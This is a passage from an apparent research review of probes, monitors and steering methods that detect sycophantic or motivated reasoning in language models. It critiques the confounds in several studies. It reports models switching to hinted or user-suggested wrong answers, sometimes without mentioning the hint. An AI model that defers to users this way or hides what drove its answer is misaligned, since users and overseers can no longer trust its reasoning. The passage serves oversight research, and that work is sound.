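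For the expert and XML hints, Mirtaheri and Belkin removed traces containing the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata". This should have removed most traces that openly deferred to the hint, though a model could still mention the hint in other words. They didn't filter traces that followed the earlier reply, so some of those may openly repeat it.

They then trained probes to recognize motivated cases from a model's activations. Their probe, called a Recursive Feature Machine, works like a weighted vote among labeled examples:

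$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sqrt{(x-x_i)^{\top}M(x-x_i)}\right).$$

Here $x$ contains the activations for a new case, and each $x_i$ contains those for a training case. The square root is the distance between $x$ and $x_i$, so similar training cases have more influence. The weights $\alpha_i$ come from fitting the labels, and $L$ sets how quickly influence fades with distance. The matrix $M$ determines which differences between activations count most. After each fit, the method changes $M$ to emphasize the directions in which a small change most affects the prediction, then fits the weights again. Mirtaheri and Belkin repeated this ten times.

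Before the model wrote any of its trace, the probes separated motivated cases from all others with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.82, averaged over question sets or types of hint, so the activations contained some information about whether the model would switch its answer.

They also compared how well the probes and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI language model, separated motivated from aligned cases. They gave GPT-5-nano the prompt, the trace, the answer and a description of the hint, and had it score how likely the answer was to depend on the hint. A probe applied before the trace did about as well as GPT-5-nano did with the full trace, and a probe applied after the trace did better, though only slightly for Llama. In one school-science question, Qwen switched from A to B because of an XML hint and argued for B without mentioning the hint. GPT-5-nano missed the switch, while the probe gave the case a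 score of 0.954.

This comparison favors the probes because they were trained on labeled examples of the same model's behavior, while GPT-5-nano received only instructions. A text classifier trained on the same labeled traces would show more clearly whether the activations contain information that the text lacks. A larger language model might also classify the traces more accurately.

### Separating motivation from wrong answers

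The probes may also have learned to recognize wrong answers. Because Mirtaheri and Belkin hinted at every option in turn, aligned answers were probably correct much more often than motivated ones. For example, if a model gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right on its own and follows half of the hints towards other options, 80 of its 100 aligned answers would be correct, compared with at most 20 of its 150 motivated ones.

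| Case | Number | Hinted answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 100 | 80 |
| Motivated | 150 | 10 |
| Resistant | 150 | 10 |

A probe that detected only whether the hinted answer was wrong, and nothing about how the hint had affected the model, would separate motivated from aligned cases with an AUROC of 0.87. It would separate motivated cases from all others with an AUROC of 0.65, the bottom of the range that Mirtaheri and Belkin found before reasoning.

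To test whether the probe detects only errors, an experimenter could compare motivated and aligned answers among wrong answers, then separately among correct ones. If the probe still separated them, it would be detecting more than errors. Stated confidence needs the same test, since a well-calibrated model would be less confident in its motivated answers simply because more of them are wrong. Mirtaheri and Belkin didn't compare their probes with stated confidence, so the experiment doesn't show which is the better detector.

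### Recovering the hint from activations

Another probe predicted which option the hint had favored. At the end of the trace, its accuracy was above 86% for Qwen and Gemma in every setting, and lower for Llama but still well above chance. The traces in this test didn't explicitly mention the expert or the XML hint.

The probe often recovered the hint from the model's activations even when the model had rejected the hint. The activations can therefore contain the hint without it determining the answer, so recovering it is not evidence of a motivated conclusion.

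Mirtaheri and Belkin also measured how accurately an expert's hint could be recovered at different points in Qwen's reasoning trace on general-knowledge questions. In one middle layer, accuracy was 99% at the start of the trace, fell close to the 25% chance level midway through and rose to 95% at the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. The result covers one model, one set of questions and one type of hint. The low accuracy midway through also doesn't show that the hint had stopped affecting the argument, because the hint remains in the prompt, where the model can use it at any time.

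### A running score for sycophancy

*MONICA* describes a system that monitors a trace while the model is writing it. After every third sentence-ending mark, the system averages the activations over the last five tokens. For each of three layers, a linear probe converts this average $h$ into a "drift score" between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Training determines the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. If the highest score exceeds 0.5, the system steers the model's activations away from a sycophantic direction, with a strength that depends on the average score. The "calibration" in the paper's full title refers to this steering, and the system doesn't use stated confidence.

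To train the probes, the researchers gave 500 common-sense questions to Qwen3-4B, with four kinds of cue towards a wrong answer. GPT-4o extracted sycophantic and independent passages from the responses, and the researchers built 4,000 training samples from them. On a validation set built the same way, probes in the middle and later layers were over 80% accurate. Activations from whole responses were much harder to separate, apparently because long stretches of ordinary reasoning diluted the signal.

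Many of the sycophantic passages probably show open deference. In one trace that the monitor flagged, Qwen3-4B noted that a professor favored C, then wrote, "I think I have to accept, so the answer is C". A person reading the trace could see the deference without a probe, so the accuracy of over 80% doesn't show how well the drift score works on traces that argue for a favored answer without mentioning the user. The researchers also classified a training response as sycophantic whenever its answer matched the wrong cue, without checking whether the model would have made the same mistake without the cue.

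The steering results give some indirect evidence that the score is useful. On questions about moral scenarios, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning answered more questions correctly when the score controlled the steering than with steering without the monitor, for all four types of cue.

But higher accuracy didn't always mean less sycophancy. The table shows results for competition mathematics with a user's wrong suggestion, averaged over three models.

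| Method | Correct answers | Suggested wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over five responses | 33.3% | 4.6% |
| Asking the model to criticize and revise its work | 36.8% | 12.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 29.4% | 9.4% |
| Steering with a fixed strength | 32.8% | 8.3% |
| MONICA | 43.8% | 13.7% |

MONICA had the highest accuracy and the highest rate of agreement with the wrong suggestion, so its advantage in accuracy must have come from making fewer other errors. The results varied widely between models, so the exact ranking of the methods is uncertain.

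### Finding the sentences that change the answer

Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, looked for the sentences that turn a model towards the user's wrong answer. Duszenko tested four small reasoning models on school-science questions. In each five-turn conversation, the user described a personal connection to the topic or uncertainty about it before asking the question and suggesting a wrong answer. Duszenko kept only questions that a model had answered correctly in at least six of ten runs without the conversation. This makes it less likely that the model gave in only because it didn't know the answer.

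To measure the effect of a sentence, Duszenko generated 20 continuations from just before it and 20 from just after it:

$$\text{importance} = \text{accuracy from before} - \text{accuracy from after}.$$

If 18 of the first 20 continuations reach the correct answer but only 6 of the second 20 do, the sentence's importance is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. A sentence in a sycophantic trace counts as a "sycophantic anchor" if its importance is at least 0.5. A "correct reasoning anchor" raises accuracy by at least 0.5.

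In one conversation, a user whose grandmother's village had been destroyed by a tsunami asked what happens at the boundaries of tectonic plates. The correct answer was earthquakes and volcanoes, but the user suggested tidal waves and sedimentation. The model reasoned correctly for four sentences, then cited the tsunami as a reason to favor the user's answer. Duszenko tracked the model's preference as the log ratio of the probabilities of the correct and suggested answers. This ratio fell from 5.4 to −2.4. If the logarithm is natural, the odds went from about 220 to 1 in favor of the correct answer to about 11 to 1 against it.

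Duszenko reports 1,462 sycophantic anchors in 101 sycophantic traces, or more than 14 per trace, which is hard to reconcile with the definition of an anchor. Since accuracy can't fall below zero, it could drop by 50 points that many times only if it repeatedly recovered in between. This is possible but unlikely, so the labels may include many sentences that weren't decisive.

Linear probes on the activations at the end of each sentence distinguished sycophantic from correct reasoning anchors with 74% to 85% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups). In real use, a detector would also have to distinguish anchors from ordinary sentences, which was possible for sycophantic anchors with 73% to 78% balanced accuracy.

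Duszenko also trained a classifier on the words in each sentence, a comparison Mirtaheri and Belkin did not make. The table gives the results when a sentence needed an importance of at least 0.2 to count as an anchor.

| Model | Activation probe | Word classifier |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% |
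| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% |

The activation probe was much better than the word classifier for Llama, about equally good for the two Qwen models, and worse for Falcon. With a minimum importance of 0.5, the probes were 5.1 and 3.1 points ahead for the Qwen models. Duszenko suggests that the relevant information in Falcon, which has a different architecture, is in a part of the model the probe didn't read.

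All of these figures may overstate how well the probes would do on new conversations. Duszenko used stratified cross-validation, which balances the types of sentence between training and test data but doesn't by itself prevent sentences from the same conversation from appearing in both. A probe could then do well partly by recognizing conversations from its training data.

Many of the sycophantic anchors openly defer to the user. Claude Opus 4.5 classified 41% as containing plausible but false reasoning, 22% as treating the user's suggestion as a requirement for the answer, and another 6% as putting support for the user ahead of correctness. A detector of these anchors therefore doesn't specifically detect motivated conclusions.

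Duszenko also used small neural networks to predict the log ratio of the two answers from activations, and they explained 48% to 74% of its variation. Duszenko calls this ratio confidence, but it measures how strongly the model prefers one answer to the other. The models didn't state how confident they were, so the study doesn't show whether they would have expressed doubt when their preference changed.

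### Whether the signal appears before reasoning

Duszenko seems to disagree with Mirtaheri and Belkin about when sycophancy becomes detectable. Duszenko's probes had balanced accuracies of 55% to 68% at the end of the prompt and 73% to 78% at the anchor. Duszenko describes the earlier figures as close to chance and concludes that sycophancy develops during reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin emphasize that motivated reasoning is already predictable at the end of the prompt.

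Mirtaheri and Belkin's results are closer to Duszenko's than their conclusions suggest. If the scores for motivated and other cases followed bell curves of equal width, Mirtaheri and Belkin's AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.82 would correspond to balanced accuracies of about 61% to 74%, which overlap with Duszenko's. Both sets of results are consistent with an early tendency to give in that becomes stronger or weaker as the model reasons. The experiments also used different probes, labels and kinds of pressure, so the remaining difference has no single clear explanation.

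### Comparing the detectors

The methods differ in what an auditor needs to build them and what they need afterwards to judge a new answer.

| Method | Needed to build it | Needed to judge a new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Responses with known errors, for each model | The stated number |
| Token probabilities | Responses with known errors, for each model | Token probabilities |
| Language model reading the trace | Instructions describing the pressure | Prompt, trace and answer |
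| Mirtaheri and Belkin's probe | Paired prompts and activations | Activations |
| MONICA's drift score | Known answers, labeled passages and activations | Activations during the trace |
| Duszenko's probe | Known answers, many continuations and activations | Activations at the end of each sentence |
| Repeated paired runs | Nothing | The same question with and without the pressure |

Only Mirtaheri and Belkin label each answer by comparing it directly with the model's answer without the hint. Their method doesn't require the correct answers, so an auditor could train such a probe on questions that nobody has solved. Duszenko's and *MONICA*'s training labels depend on known answers, and those probes may not work as well on questions of opinion.

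Users of a commercial model usually can't see its activations and may not see its full reasoning trace. They are left with its stated confidence, the wording of its replies and repeated runs. Methods that use only text also have limits. Feng and colleagues found few consistent stylistic signs of bias, and *Talked Out of the Truth* found that the length of a reasoning trace was not a reliable sign of sycophancy.

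Repeated paired runs provide the most direct evidence, although they can't identify which of the favored answers depended on the pressure. They also require a version of the prompt without the user's view, which is easy to write when the view is one sentence but harder when the user has hinted at it throughout a long conversation, as in Duszenko's experiment.

The other methods can score a single trace, but a high score is far from proof that the answer is motivated. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers that match the user's view are motivated, and a detector has an AUROC of 0.82, the top of the range Mirtaheri and Belkin report for detection before reasoning. If the scores of motivated and unmotivated answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 80 of the motivated answers also flags about 290 of the other 900, so only about one in five flagged answers is motivated. The detector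 could still be useful for choosing which answers to rerun without the user's view.

Stated confidence might improve such a detector even though it is weak on its own. An experimenter could test this by asking for a confidence number after each trace in Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiment, then comparing a probe that uses only activations with one that also uses the number. The experimenter should test both probes on new questions and new kinds of pressure. If adding the number improved detection only when motivated answers were wrong and aligned ones were right, the number would probably be helping the probe detect errors rather than motivation.
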